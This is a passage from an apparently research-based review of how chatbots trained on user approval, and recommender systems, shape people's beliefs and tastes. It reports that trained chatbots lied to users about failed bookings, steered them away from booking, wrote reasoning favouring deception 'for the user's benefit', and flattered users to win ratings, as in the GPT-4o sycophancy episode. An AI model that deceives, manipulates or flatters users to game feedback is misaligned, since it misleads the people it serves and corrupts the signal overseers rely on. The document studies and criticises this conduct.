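The fixes that Williams and colleagues tried only partly worked. Mixing ordinary safety examples into the training did little, even when they made up as much as 75% of the data, though it improved the model's test scores. Using a second AI model to find and remove harmful conversations before training helped somewhat more. In the booking setting, this filtering stopped the chatbot from lying about failed bookings, but the chatbot learned instead to talk people out of booking, for example by asking whether they really wanted to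 visit New York in such weather. Customers might never notice that they had been talked out of a trip, whereas they would eventually have found out about a missing ticket.

The researchers also let one trained model write out its reasoning before it replied. The reasoning nearly always defended harmful advice as good for the user and sometimes openly favoured deceiving people for their own benefit. This resembles the intent that some definitions of manipulation require, but Williams and colleagues don't conclude that the model had such intent, because earlier research suggests that a model's written reasoning may not match how it produces its answer.

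### Limits of simulated users

The simulated users followed the researchers' instructions, so the experiment can't show how many real people would reward such behaviour. In the advice setting, the researchers also stipulated that users who took the harmful step would have a good experience, which they admit is unrealistic.

They argue in defence that only a small minority needs to give bad feedback for the problem to arise. This is convincing for the booking setting, where users could not see that the tool had failed, so anyone might thank the chatbot for a ticket that did not exist. It is less convincing for therapy, because the model received a written sketch of each user's character, which a commercial chatbot would have to piece together from what people tell it. Still, the result held when the sketches did not call the vulnerable users gullible, and chatbots that remember past conversations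 have plenty of material for inferring a user's character.

The experiment is also mostly about chatbots gaming ratings rather than changing users' tastes. The simulated therapy users already want the harmful thing when the conversation starts. Only the advice setting resembles the case of Bob and the conspiracy theories, because there the chatbot could steer someone into an action that raised their later ratings. Williams and colleagues also tried optimisation horizons of up to ten steps, but training became unstable and produced no more harm than horizons of one or two. The prediction that longer horizons allow more influence therefore remains untested for chatbots of this kind.

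### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

OpenAI ran into a related problem with real users after it updated GPT-4o, a model it offered in ChatGPT, on 24 and 25 April 2025. The new version flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them towards impulsive actions. The update included a new reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings.

Before the release, some of OpenAI's expert testers reported that the model's behaviour felt slightly off, though they worried more about its tone than about sycophancy. No test in the release process measured sycophancy directly. The model did well on the standard evaluations, and the small group of users who tried it in an A/B test seemed to like it. OpenAI weighed these results against the testers' impressions and decided to release the update, a decision it later called wrong.

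By Sunday 27 April the problem was clear. That night the company changed the model's standing instructions to reduce the effect, and on Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about a day.

The update combined the thumbs data with other changes, including ones to memory and to how recent the training data was. Each had looked beneficial by itself, but OpenAI's early assessment was that together they weakened its main reward signal, which had been holding sycophancy in check, and that user feedback probably amplified the shift. The company also saw cases in which memory made the flattery worse, though it had no evidence of a broad effect.

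OpenAI's account doesn't compare versions trained with and without the new signal, so it is unknown how much of the sycophancy came from the thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Meta's experiment with Love reactions is better evidence about causes because it varied one weight and held the others fixed. The GPT-4o episode is more useful as evidence about release checks. The A/B test and the new reward both measured whether users liked the replies, so the test was poorly suited to catching a model that had learned to please them. OpenAI has since said that it will test for sycophancy and will block a release over behaviour problems even if the A/B results are good.

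Sycophancy also appears in other models. Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, tested 11 models from several companies and found that they endorsed users' actions 49% more often than human advisers did. The team also selected 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they behaved badly, all in cases where the community had judged the poster to be in the wrong. The models sided with the poster in 51% of them. How much of this comes from feedback training is uncertain. Williams and colleagues point out that models may also pick up sycophancy from the text they are first trained on.

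### What users approve of

The largest study of user approval in ordinary chatbot use is *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026), by Anthropic, which makes the chatbot Claude, and outside collaborators. It analysed 1.5 million Claude conversations from one week in December 2025. The paper defines a person as situationally disempowered to the extent that their beliefs are inaccurate, their value judgements are not authentically their own, or their actions do not fit their values.

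A transcript seldom reveals what someone truly values, so the researchers mainly measured the potential for disempowerment. They looked for reality distortion potential, as when a chatbot confirms a user's belief that relatives are spying on them. Value judgement distortion potential arises when users hand their moral judgements to the chatbot, such as by asking whether their partner is a bad person. Action distortion potential arises when they hand over decisions or acts that express their values, such as the wording of a break-up message. The researchers counted a distortion as actualised if the transcript also contained signs that it had happened, such as the user expressing regret or acting on a false belief.

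Severe cases were rare.

| Finding | Share of conversations | Roughly |
|---|---|---|
| Severe reality distortion potential | 0.076% | 1 in 1,300 |
| Actualised reality distortion | 0.048% | 1 in 2,100 |
| Actualised action distortion | 0.018% | 1 in 5,600 |

The other two kinds of severe potential were rarer than reality distortion but still occurred in more than 1 in 10,000 conversations. The researchers found no actualised distortion of value judgements in this sample. Moderate or severe potential of any kind occurred in about 8% of conversations on relationships and lifestyle, compared with under 1% of those on software development. At the rate in this sample, a chatbot with 100 million conversations a day would have about 76,000 with severe reality distortion potential.

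These numbers are approximate. Another AI model graded the conversations on a four-level scale, and over 95% of its grades fell within one level of a human's, which is a lenient test with so few levels. The count of actualised cases is probably too low, since someone who regrets following the chatbot's advice may never return to say so.

Sharma and colleagues examined more than 500,000 conversations that users had rated between late 2024 and late 2025. Conversations with moderate or severe potential for any of the three distortions received a higher share of thumbs-up ratings than the overall baseline, as did those in which reality distortion had actually occurred. But the share was well below the baseline when users had actually acted against their values or made judgements that did not fit those values.

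Regret helps to explain the difference. Some users had sent a partner or relative a message that Claude drafted, then came back upset, saying things like "it wasn't me". Regret is also one of the signs used to place conversations in this group, so the group's low ratings partly reflect how it was defined. People who had come to accept conspiracy theories mostly went on believing them, so they had no reason to complain. Thumbs ratings can therefore correct a chatbot for a harm that users notice, but may reward it for a false belief because users came to accept that belief.

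These findings do not show that the conversations caused the beliefs, or that people preferred disempowering replies to the alternatives. Someone who arrives convinced that the neighbours are watching may leave just as convinced. Nobody knows how the same users would have rated a more cautious answer, and each rating covers a whole conversation rather than a single reply. Subject matter does not explain the higher ratings, because the pattern was similar across subjects, but people who want reassurance may both ask for it more often and rate more generously. The share of rated conversations with disempowerment potential also rose over the year, and Sharma and colleagues could not tell how much of the rise came from new models, different users or greater candour.

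They then checked whether one of Anthropic's reward models favoured disempowering replies, as users' ratings did. Claude wrote 32 replies to each of 360 artificial prompts that invited disempowering answers, and the reward model chose the best reply from larger and larger sets. The share of disempowering replies among the winners barely changed as the sets grew; it would have risen if the model had favoured them. This reward model, trained to favour helpful, honest and harmless replies, favoured disempowering replies less than raw thumbs-up and thumbs-down data would suggest, but it did not discourage them either.

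### Approval depends on the question

In *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying*, Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues (2026) had 500 people briefly discuss a personal problem with each of three unlabelled chatbots, one sycophantic, one neutral and one challenging. Asked which they would most like to keep talking to, 54.6% chose the sycophantic one, compared with the third expected by chance. People who chose it tended to say that it understood them best and was easy to talk to, but they were no more likely than the others to say that it gave the most useful advice.

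Users' preferences can change with the question they are asked. *LLMs as Oracles* (2026), a study of how people use chatbots for subjective personal questions, reports that users preferred a model's original replies to those of a retrained version when they gave their immediate preference. When they took self-discovery into account, which a thumbs-up button does not prompt users to do, they chose the retrained version more often, though not reliably more than half the time.

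### Sycophantic advice and people's judgement

Cheng and colleagues measured how sycophantic advice affects the people who receive it. In their most realistic experiment, 800 people each talked to a chatbot for eight rounds about a real conflict from their past. The researchers randomly assigned each person a sycophantic or non-sycophantic version. On seven-point scales, those with the sycophantic version rated themselves about one point more in the right than the others did, and about half a point less willing to apologise or otherwise repair the relationship.

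In two further experiments, 1,605 people imagined themselves in someone else's conflict and read a single reply. The effects on how much they felt in the right were larger, at about two points in one experiment and one and a half in the other. Neither the reply's tone, warm or mechanical, nor whether participants thought it came from a human or an AI significantly changed these effects. In the live chat, people rated the sycophantic replies about 9% higher in quality and said they were 13% more likely to use the chatbot again.

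The comparison exaggerates what flattery alone does. According to the 2025 preprint by Cheng, Lee and colleagues, the non-sycophantic chatbot in the live chat was instructed to treat the user's actions as unreasonable and morally unacceptable. The one-point difference is therefore between people whose chatbot took their side and people whose chatbot took the other side. Some of it may come from the critical chatbot making people doubt themselves. It is unknown how either group would have felt after talking to a neutral chatbot, or to nobody.

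Another experiment gives some reason to take that possibility seriously. *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap* (2026) compared an ordinary chatbot with two sycophantic versions and an "objective" one in short discussions of opinion statements. People changed their opinions about equally often with all four, but the objective chatbot moved them towards disagreeing with the statement, compared with the ordinary one. Participants also rated the objective chatbot as less respectful than the most sycophantic version (3.66 compared with 4.47). A company that trained on respect ratings would therefore have trained away the objective chatbot's distinct effect on opinions.

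Cheng and colleagues measured the effects only once, right after the conversation, so their results don't show whether the effects last. A man who feels less like apologising to his sister in the afternoon may still call her that evening. Even if he doesn't, the study covers only his view of one quarrel and doesn't show that he values his family less.

### Five days of relationship advice

Longer trials can at least detect whether an effect grows. In *Tailored to you*, a Google DeepMind study, Akbulut, Breuch and colleagues (2026) asked people to discuss relationship topics with a chatbot for 15 to 20 minutes a day over five days. One group's chatbot had no information about them, a second group's received summaries of their earlier conversations, and a third group's received a profile based on a long questionnaire. The analysis covers the 992 people who finished.

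Personalisation made no difference to most outcomes, though the researchers had expected it to. In all three groups, people felt closer to the chatbot each day, by about 0.15 points per session. They also came to see it as more competent and useful, and became more willing to take its advice. On the first day, advice from the personalised chatbots was less welcome, perhaps because a chatbot that already seems to know you can feel presumptuous. Akbulut and colleagues conclude that repeated exposure contributed more than personalisation to several of the changes.

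The comparison between the groups supports that conclusion. But no group went without a chatbot, so the measured effect of "exposure" may include other effects of spending five days in a paid study, such as getting used to the questionnaires. The results also exclude the roughly 10% of participants who dropped out, and people who disliked the chatbot may have been more likely to leave.

After the study, participants were more willing to say it is acceptable for people to seek friendship from chatbots and share intimate information with them. Those who used the unpersonalised chatbot or the one with memory also became less comfortable asking other people for advice. The group whose chatbot had the questionnaire profile did not become less comfortable asking friends and experts. The researchers suggest that a chatbot drawing on survey answers feels more like a machine and so competes less with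 human advisers. This explanation is a guess, and the drop in comfort itself needs to be confirmed by comparison with a group that did not talk to a chatbot.

### Trials of three and four weeks

Ibrahim and colleagues did include such a group. Over three weeks, 1,364 American adults had either 12 conversations with a sycophantic, neutral or challenging chatbot, or none. The neutral chatbot improved on earlier designs because a second AI pass removed approving language from its replies without adding criticism. The researchers chose topics in which the user was considering something possibly unwise, such as ending a friendship or neglecting sleep, so that flattery could do harm.

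People usually prefer to take personal problems to friends and family rather than to a chatbot. This preference was 0.37 points weaker, on a seven-point scale, with the sycophantic chatbot than with the neutral one. The question concerned the particular chatbot each person had used, so people might well have rated the more agreeable one higher without any growing taste for AI advice in general. The difference also appeared early and then persisted, which fits this explanation better than it fits a slow shift in preferences.

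Participants with the sycophantic chatbot reported less satisfaction with their real-world social interactions than the neutral group, averaging 5.51 out of 7 compared with 5.70. The effect is small. In a random pairing of one person from each group, the person with the sycophantic chatbot would be the less satisfied about 56% of the time. They spent as much time with other people as before. Ibrahim and colleagues think the chatbot raised the standard by which people judged their friends. In a separate experiment, a single sycophantic conversation led people to expect that a friend or relative would take more effort to understand them. However, social satisfaction was an exploratory measure, and the main tests found no difference between the groups in humility or in how well people felt others understood them.

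*LLMs as Oracles* includes a three-week study of how often people turned to a sycophantic or a balanced chatbot for answers about themselves and their lives. A direct comparison found no difference between the two groups' trends. The increase was statistically significant only for people with the sycophantic chatbot, but that alone does not show that sycophancy caused it.

The best evidence of a change in what users want comes from a trial in Britain. In *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*, Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025) asked 2,028 adults to talk to a chatbot every weekday for four weeks. The researchers adjusted one language model's internal activity to make five versions, ranging from cold and formal to warm and relationship-seeking. Another 1,506 people had one conversation and came back a month later, which helps distinguish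 the effect of repeated use from that of the passage of time.

Kirk and colleagues borrow a distinction from addiction research between liking, the pleasure something gives, and wanting, the urge to seek it out. The two usually go together, but a smoker can crave a cigarette and barely enjoy it. On a 100-point scale, people at first found the relationship-seeking chatbots 11 points more engaging than the cold ones, but by the twentieth session the difference had shrunk to 4 points. Meanwhile, people's sadness at the end of conversations rose, and it rose faster for those with the relationship-seeking versions. So did their intention to seek AI companionship in future. Four weeks of use brought no discernible benefit to their emotional or social health.

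People enjoying a chatbot less while wanting it more is close to what critics of feedback training fear. Some details make the result less dramatic. The sadness grew among users of every version, mostly in the last week, when they were about to lose the chatbot, and people can be sad to lose something without depending on it. Discussing personal topics instead of politics, which was randomly assigned, raised reliance on the chatbot by about 9 points, compared with 3 for the relationship-seeking style.

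Ratings from a first conversation overstate how engaging people will find a warm chatbot after a month, so a company that trains on those ratings will make its chatbot warmer than its regular users would choose.

### How little measures lasting preference change

Almost none of this research measures lasting changes in what users want. Most of the outcomes are ratings of a chatbot, feelings about a single quarrel or intentions for the near future. Kirk and colleagues come closest by measuring people's intention to seek AI companionship, but that intention doesn't establish an enduring change in what a person wants. Ibrahim and colleagues say it is still unknown whether the effects they found would grow or level off over months or years.

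The evidence linking feedback training to changes in users is also incomplete. In the trials of sycophantic and relationship-seeking chatbots, researchers produced the behaviour with instructions or by adjusting the model's internal activity, rather than by training the model on user feedback. Meta randomly assigned real users to chatbots with different amounts of feedback training, but its published results cover only the replies and the users' reactions to them.

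A direct test would combine the two designs. Researchers would ask people what they want from their friendships, work and free time, then randomly assign them a chatbot trained on user feedback, the same chatbot without that training, or no chatbot. Some months after the conversations stopped, they would offer everyone the same choices and ask the same questions again. The group without a chatbot would be the baseline, and the delay would let researchers distinguish a lasting change from the mood left by the last conversation.

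## Whether recommender systems narrow what people see and want

Recommenders have been in use far longer than today's chatbots, and companies have tested them on millions of people. Field experiments show clearly that recommenders change what people see and choose. The experiments give much less support to the common worry that recommenders narrow people's tastes by learning what they like and showing them more of it, partly because hardly any of them measured tastes.

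### Exposure, preference and amplification

A person's exposure narrows when a system shows them a smaller range of things, and their preferences narrow when they come to want a smaller range. Amplification strengthens a taste they already had. Each can happen without the others. Suppose a woman's listening is 90% pop and 10% jazz. If her music app stops showing her jazz, her exposure has narrowed, but she may want jazz as much as before. If the app instead strengthens her liking for jazz until she chooses it 30% of the time, it has amplified an existing taste and made her listening more varied.

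| Change | Data that would show it |
|---|---|
| Narrowing of exposure | Records of what the system showed, compared with what similar people saw under another system |
| Narrowing of preference | Choices from one varied menu, offered to users and to a comparison group some time after the trial |
| Amplification | The same menu offered before and after, with users moving further than the comparison group towards what they already liked |

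A company's profile of a user is poor evidence of what that user prefers. In the simulations in *Feedback Loop and Bias Amplification in Recommender Systems* (2020), repeated rounds of recommendation reduced the overall variety of recommendations and shifted the users' recorded profiles, even though the simulated users' actual tastes never changed.

### Three models of the feedback loop

Several theoretical models show how tastes could narrow, given an assumption about how they respond to what people see. Jiang, Chiappa and colleagues (2019), in *Degenerate Feedback Loops in Recommender Systems*, separate the "filter bubble", meaning the limited selection a system shows, from the "echo chamber", meaning the effect of repeated exposure on a person's interest. Their simulated loop has four steps:

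1. The recommender picks five items from its catalogue.
2. The user clicks on each with a probability that depends on their interest in it. Zero interest gives a 50% chance, and higher interest gives a higher one.
3. A click raises the user's interest in that item by a small step, and ignoring the item lowers it by the same step.
4. The recommender updates its estimates and picks again.

An item with an interest of 1 gets a click 73% of the time, so in 100 showings, interest takes about 73 steps up and 27 down. The higher interest climbs, the more the upward steps outnumber the downward ones. Below zero, downward steps outnumber upward ones, increasingly so as interest falls. Jiang and colleagues call a user's interests degenerate if they move arbitrarily far from where they started. They prove that this happens under mild conditions if the system keeps showing the same item forever.

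In the simulation, clicking on some items lowers the user's interest in them, as when someone tires of a joke. With every method except random selection, both the items shown and the user's strongest interests still soon narrowed to the five that reinforced themselves most. Items that people tire of presumably didn't prevent this because they get fewer clicks, so the recommender stops showing them.

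Jiang and colleagues found that more accurate recommenders narrowed users' interests faster. Adding some randomness usually slows the narrowing, but it can also speed it up by helping the system find the items whose appeal grows most with exposure. They favour a steady supply of new items as the remedy, because it lets a system limit how often it shows any one of them.

Kalimeris, Bhagat and colleagues (2021), in *Preference Amplification in Recommender Systems*, object that this model treats every item as unrelated to the rest. Real recommenders predict that someone who likes one thriller will like another. The paper studies matrix factorisation, which describes each user and each item with a short list of numbers and combines the two lists into a score, s. The predicted chance that the user will like the item is σ(s) = 1 / (1 + exp(−s)), and the system shows high-scoring items more often.

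The user's true chance of liking the item differs a little from the prediction:

true chance = σ(s) + γ · α · r(s), where r(s) = 2.33 · s · exp(−s²).

Here γ is the user's sensitivity to influence, and α is the room left before the chance reaches 1 (or 0, if the score is negative). The drift r(s) has the same sign as the score and fades when the score is extreme, because people with firm opinions change less. At the lowest sensitivity simulated, 0.2, if the system predicts a 60% chance that a user will like an item, the user likes it about 66% of the time. The system learns from the extra likes and raises its prediction. The user's true chance then exceeds the new prediction too, and the cycle repeats.

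Kalimeris and colleagues prove that this process has no stable resting point. The proof is sound, but the result depends mostly on the assumption that the user's liking is always a little stronger than the system predicts. Under that assumption, the system's predictions can never catch up.

Dean and Morgenstern (2022), in *Preference Dynamics Under Personalized Recommendations*, represent a person's taste and each item as arrows of length one, p and q. Their overlap p·q runs from −1 for complete dislike to 1 for a perfect match. After each recommendation the taste becomes

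p + η(p·q)q, rescaled to length one,

where η sets how impressionable the person is. People therefore move towards items they like and away from items they dislike. With η at 0.1, someone whose overlap with an item starts at 0.5 will reach about 0.97 after seeing it 20 times.

In this model a recommender can succeed without finding out what anyone likes best. It can pick any item the user mildly likes and repeat it until the user's taste matches. If a catalogue has few items, everyone near a given item ends up with the same taste, which Dean and Morgenstern call mode collapse. They show that a random mixture of items can hold a taste roughly steady because the pulls in different directions cancel out, though this needs a varied catalogue and a good estimate of the original taste. (*Estimating and Penalizing Preference Shift in Recommender Systems* (2021) instead proposes estimating unwanted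 shifts and penalising them.)

In all three models, narrowing comes from preferences that reinforce themselves. *Accounting for AI and Users Shaping One Another* (Dean, Dong and colleagues, 2024) reviews this literature and also describes models with other assumptions, including that users get bored, move away from what they see or change with the seasons. Researchers have mostly used such models to predict or control harms, and much less to measure how real people respond. One field test cited in the review found that an item's appeal changes over time, contrary to an assumption built into many recommenders.

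### How boredom can reverse the result

An invented example shows how much depends on the assumption. A user likes topic A at 0.55 and topic B at 0.45, and the recommender shows only A. Each round closes 2% of the gap between A and 1 and removes 2% of B. After n rounds,

A = 1 − 0.45 × 0.98ⁿ and B = 0.45 × 0.98ⁿ.

After 50 rounds, A is about 0.84 and B about 0.16. Exposure narrowed in the first round, when B disappeared from the feed, while the preference narrowed gradually. The small initial lead determined the outcome, since a user who had started with B at 0.55 would have ended up with the opposite taste.

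Now suppose that the user also gets bored, so that each round of A moves 4% of A's current value over to B. The rule for A becomes

new A = 0.94 × old A + 0.02.

B overtakes A in the fifth round. If the recommender keeps showing only A, the user ends up preferring B by about two to one.

| Boredom per round | A after 50 rounds | B after 50 rounds |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.84 | 0.16 |
| 1% | 0.64 | 0.36 |
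| 4% | 0.34 | 0.66 |

A recommender that followed the user's current preference would switch to B after the fifth round. It would then alternate between the two topics, and the user's liking for each would stay close to 0.5. If boredom is weaker, at 1%, liking for A still rises but levels off at about two-thirds. A system that always shows the favourite topic can therefore narrow a person's tastes or keep them balanced, depending on how quickly the person tires of a topic.

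Real boredom is also often temporary. Someone who has had enough cookery videos tonight may want them again on Saturday, so researchers who survey people straight after a long session could mistake boredom for a change of taste.

### Experiments on variety in viewing and listening

The largest recent experiment found that better recommendations slightly increased variety. *Recommendation Quality and the Concentration of Consumption* (Aridor, Chou and colleagues, 2026) analysed a 60-day trial with 8.56 million Netflix subscribers in early 2025. Some subscribers kept the recommender as it was at the start, while others received every update Netflix made during the trial. All the researchers worked for Netflix during the project.

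To measure concentration, the researchers squared each title's share of all plays and added up the results. Ten equally popular titles would score 0.1, and a single title with every play would score 1. The updates lowered this index by 5.7% for recommendations and 1.2% for plays. Viewing moved away from the most popular 5% of titles, mostly towards moderately popular ones. The least popular half barely gained. Aridor and colleagues explain that a recommender has little data on titles that few people watch, so a weaker system recommends hits, while a better one can predict who would enjoy less popular titles.

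This index describes the audience as a whole. If a hundred people each watched a different film over and over, variety across the audience would be high, but no individual would have any. In the Netflix trial, subscribers played 1.2% more distinct titles, while their total plays rose by only 0.62%. That suggests slightly more variety per person, though counting titles doesn't show how similar they are.

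The trial also compared a newer recommender with an older one, so it can't show what people would watch with no recommender. *The Value of Personalized Recommendations* (2025) comes closer by using a model of Netflix viewers' choices. It estimates that random recommendations would cut engagement by 16% and hardly improve variety, while recommending the most popular titles to everyone would reduce variety. Netflix did not give people random recommendations, so these are forecasts.

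In an experiment at Spotify by Holtz and colleagues (2020), cited by Aridor and colleagues, personalised podcast recommendations increased listening and made it more varied across the whole audience. But each listener's podcasts became less varied, by about 12% on average. This is clear evidence that personalisation can narrow what individuals consume, but weaker evidence that it narrows their tastes, since people may just have played what the app showed them.

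Exposure can also stay narrow because a recommender lacks data. *Unintended Consequences of Recommender System Interventions* (Luo, Yao and Zhang, 2026) studies a short-video platform's attempt to get users to go to bed. Between 1 and 5 a.m., the platform promoted clips of celebrities telling viewers to get some rest, but only to a randomly chosen group. That group's late-night use rose by 14.75% during the campaign week and its overall use by 2.18%, and use remained higher for weeks after the campaign ended.

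Luo and colleagues explain that the recommender had been showing some users too few celebrity videos. Those users had little chance to click on them, so the system's estimate of their interest stayed low. The campaign led them to click on celebrity videos, and the recommender then showed them more. The researchers think this fits the evidence better than persuasion or novelty. If they are right, these users had been seeing a narrower range of videos than they were interested in. Some may still have acquired a taste for celebrity videos during the campaign, but this is hard to tell from viewing records.

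Kalimeris and colleagues tested a direct remedy at Facebook. They found users whose recommended videos had averaged more than 25% borderline nudity over a week, then cut the ranking scores of such videos to a tenth for half of them, with 37,000 people in each group. Over three weeks, the treated users saw fewer of these videos and interacted with content up to 2% more. Some of them had probably been getting more of this material than they wanted. That is some evidence against the idea that their tastes had changed as fast as the feed, but the experiment didn't measure tastes, so it doesn't test the drift in the model.

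### Experiments on political feeds

Most experiments on feeds have measured political opinions. Liu, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Short-term exposure to filter-bubble recommendation systems has limited polarization effects*, built a site that imitated YouTube and ran four experiments with 8,883 people in total. In the first three, participants watched up to five videos about gun control or the minimum wage. After the first video, they chose each one from four suggestions. For some participants, three of the four suggestions took the same side as the previous video, while others got two from each side.

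The slanted suggestions changed what people watched. The share of videos watched that were liberal rose by 6 percentage points among liberals and fell by 12 among conservatives. But opinions hardly changed. The experiments could reliably detect shifts of 0.02 to 0.04 on a scale from 0 to 1, and nearly all the comparisons showed no detectable effect. The exceptions were in the third experiment, where there were small conservative shifts of 0.03 among conservatives and 0.05 among moderates whose first video was conservative. The fourth experiment, which assigned some people to increasingly extreme videos, also found no substantial effect.

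The choice of first video shifted moderates' opinions, so the survey questions were sensitive enough to detect persuasion. But the trial was very short. People watched for 23 minutes on average, and in the invented example without boredom, five rounds would raise A only from 0.55 to 0.59. Liu and colleagues say they can't rule out effects over months or years, or on a small group of susceptible people. Their results are evidence against rapid, widespread radicalisation on these two issues.

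A longer trial on Facebook and Instagram also found no detectable effect on opinions. During the 2020 US election, academics working with Meta gave some users a chronological feed instead of the usual algorithmic one for three months. *The political effects of X's feed algorithm* (Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues, 2026) reports that this changed the political content people saw and reduced their use of the platforms, but did not detectably affect polarisation or political attitudes.

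Gauthier and colleagues suspected that switching off an algorithm might not undo its effects. In the summer of 2023 they paid 4,965 American users of X to keep to either the algorithmic or the chronological feed for about seven weeks. They assigned the feeds at random, so some people switched in each direction and others kept the feed they already used.

| Outcome | Switching the algorithm on | Switching it off |
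|---|---|---|
| Engagement with X | +0.14 standard deviations | −0.06 (not significant) |
| Conservative views on policy and current events | +0.12 standard deviations | No significant change |
| Partisanship and hostility to the other party | No significant change | No significant change |
| Following any conservative account | From 8.0% to 11.7% of users | No significant change |

An effect of 0.12 standard deviations is modest. If one person were picked at random from each group, the one who had switched to the algorithm would be more conservative about 53% of the time. On individual questions, those who switched were 5.5 percentage points more likely to call the investigations into Donald Trump unacceptable and 7.4 points less likely to view Ukraine's president favourably.

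The accounts people followed help explain why switching the algorithm off had so little effect. The algorithm led people to follow conservative activists, whose posts would then appear in a chronological feed too. Among people who had switched to the algorithm, the chronological feed contained 60% more posts from conservative accounts than for those who had never switched. A trial that only turns an algorithm off compares people who have already chosen their accounts with the algorithm's help.

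The difference between the two switches may have other causes. Only 24% of participants had been using the chronological feed, which X users have to choose deliberately, and they may respond to an algorithm differently from everyone else. Gauthier and colleagues adjusted for age, education and other recorded characteristics, but acknowledge that unmeasured traits, such as a desire for control, could contribute.

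The X experiment is also better evidence of a shift in opinion than of narrowing. The algorithm raised the conservative share of political posts from 5.4% to 9.3% for Democrats, which made their feeds more mixed, and from 52.4% to 54.2% for Republicans and independents. The change in opinions seemed to come almost entirely from Republicans and independents. This looks like amplification of an existing leaning, but the sample was too small to compare the groups reliably.

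The amount of hostile or anti-democratic content in a political feed may matter more than its ideological variety. Gauthier and colleagues cite another experiment on X, in which researchers changed how people felt about the other party by moving posts expressing partisan hostility or anti-democratic attitudes up or down the feed. An expert quoted by Science Media Centre Spain suggests that this helps explain the mixed evidence, because trials that adjust only the ideological mix often have little effect. The expert cautions that the effects were short-term and that the trial took place at the most heated stage of the 2024 US election.

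### Users' own choices

What people see depends on their own choices as well as on what a recommender suggests. An early analysis of Facebook, cited by Jiang and colleagues, found that users' own choices did more than the algorithm to create echo chambers. In *YouTube Algorithm Steers People Away From Radical Content*, Brown (2024) quotes a researcher from a study of YouTube who said that people would probably see less radical content by following recommendations at random than they normally do.

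*The Amplification Paradox in Recommender Systems* (2023) uses a simulation to explain how an algorithm might recommend extreme material without causing people to watch much of it. In the simulation, most users get little value from extreme items and a few get a great deal. An automated test account that accepts every suggestion may therefore end up watching videos that most people would skip.

Users' choices make both positive and null findings harder to interpret. A rise in viewing may reflect a taste the person already had, as with the football fan's clicks on angry posts. But earlier recommendations may have helped to form choices that seem independent of today's recommendations, as the followed accounts on X suggest. The average effect can also be zero when users change in opposite ways, for example if half grow fonder of a topic and the other half get equally bored with it.

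Political attitudes are an indirect measure of taste. A person could lose interest in everything except videos about the minimum wage without changing their opinion on it, and a survey of their opinions would not detect this. They could also change their opinion after one good argument and keep watching the same mix of football and cookery videos. A more direct test would offer people the same varied choices before the trial and again some months after it, which none of these experiments did.

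## What lock-in is, for one person and for a population

Lock-in is a state in which a preference, belief or value persists because the process that produced it also makes it hard to reverse. A shift in someone's tastes under the influence of a feed or chatbot is not lock-in if it reverses once they stop using the system. Lock-in can develop between one person and one system, or across millions of people who use the same system. Researchers have fairly precise models of both, but little evidence that either has happened.

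### Persistence and difficulty of reversal

The QWERTY keyboard is the standard example of technological lock-in. People learn the layout because keyboards have it, and manufacturers keep making it because people have learned it. Anyone with a better layout has to persuade both typists and manufacturers to switch.

A habit also persists, but it may change when circumstances do. Zhu, Rzeszotarski and Mimno (2026), in *Priming, Path-dependence, and Plasticity*, studied how 7,955 people worded their requests to a chatbot. Most people settled on a few phrasings within a handful of conversations and kept using them. But when users moved from GPT-3.5 to the newer GPT-4, they started experimenting again, which suggests their phrasing was a habit rather than lock-in.

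Popularity and agreement are not lock-in either. A song can be popular in July and forgotten by October. Nearly everyone has agreed for centuries that the Earth goes round the Sun, but the evidence still supports that belief, and astronomers would give it up if the evidence turned against it. A locked-in belief would survive such a change. So how widely or how long people have held a view can't show that it is locked in. Researchers need to see whether people keep the view when they encounter new evidence, a good argument or a different system.

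Lock-in is a matter of degree, and it isn't always bad. Few people would want their society to be easily talked back into slavery.

### Reward lock-in for one person

A company that worries about its system changing people might decide to score everything by what each person wanted at the start. Carroll, Foote and colleagues call this the initial reward objective. In the notation of their DR-MDP, it is

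R_θ₀(step 0) + R_θ₀(step 1) + … + R_θ₀(step H−1).

The person as they were at the start, θ₀, scores every later step. A company would come close to this by fitting a reward model to someone's ratings in January and then training a chatbot to maximise that model's scores over long conversations. This is appealing because the system can't raise its score by making the person a more generous rater, since later ratings don't count.

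The drawback of training a system on a person's initial preferences is that people sometimes change for good reasons. Carroll, Foote and colleagues imagine Charlie, who endorses some unhealthy thought patterns when he starts using a therapy chatbot. A chatbot trained on his initial preferences would encourage those patterns, even if he would otherwise have come to question them.

The system may also undo a change that has happened. Suppose Bob, from Carroll, Foote and colleagues' conspiracy example, already believes in conspiracy theories when the company collects his ratings, so the reward model learns to score them highly. If he later happens to lose interest, he would rate another conspiracy video badly, but the reward model would still score it highly. The policy that earns the most reward is therefore to show him the video and convert him back. They call this reward lock-in.

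Collecting new ratings may not help. If Bob has a one-in-twenty chance of losing his conspiracy beliefs at each step, and the system always restores them at the next step, he will be a conspiracy theorist about 95% of the time. If the company surveys him at a random moment, he will probably ask for more conspiracy theories, and the new reward model will match the old one. The survey would be more informative if the company first switched the system off for a while.

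The initial reward objective can also push people away from their first preferences. In an example adapted from the philosopher Derek Parfit, a man called Derek wants above all to be a poet, even if it makes him unhappy. His AI assistant motivates him to become one, and he finds that he hates it. Although his preference has changed completely, the assistant keeps encouraging him, because its target is locked in and only the original Derek's scores count.

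Carroll, Foote and colleagues offer this objective as one possible interpretation of how companies use reward models. Most chatbot reward models pool ratings from many people, so an outdated model would preserve their average taste rather than Bob's. A chatbot that remembers each user is closer to Bob's case.

### Assistants with an outdated picture of the user

Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero (2026), in *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms*, model a personal assistant that does keep updating its picture of the user, but with a delay. V stands for the person's values, M for the assistant's picture of them, and E for the values that would best suit the person's current social environment. For a single user, the core of the model is

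change in V = a(M − V) + w(E − V)

change in M = u(V − M).

Here a is the strength of the assistant's pull on the person, w is how fast the person learns from their surroundings, and u is how fast the assistant updates. The assistant acts on a running average of the person's past values, which draws the person back towards those values even though the assistant has no goal of changing anyone.

If the environment changes at a steady rate, the person trails behind it by

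(1/w) × (1 + a/u)

steps' worth of change. The table uses the paper's default settings for w (0.05) and u (0.1). The last column also follows from the equations, for a sudden change after which the environment stays still.

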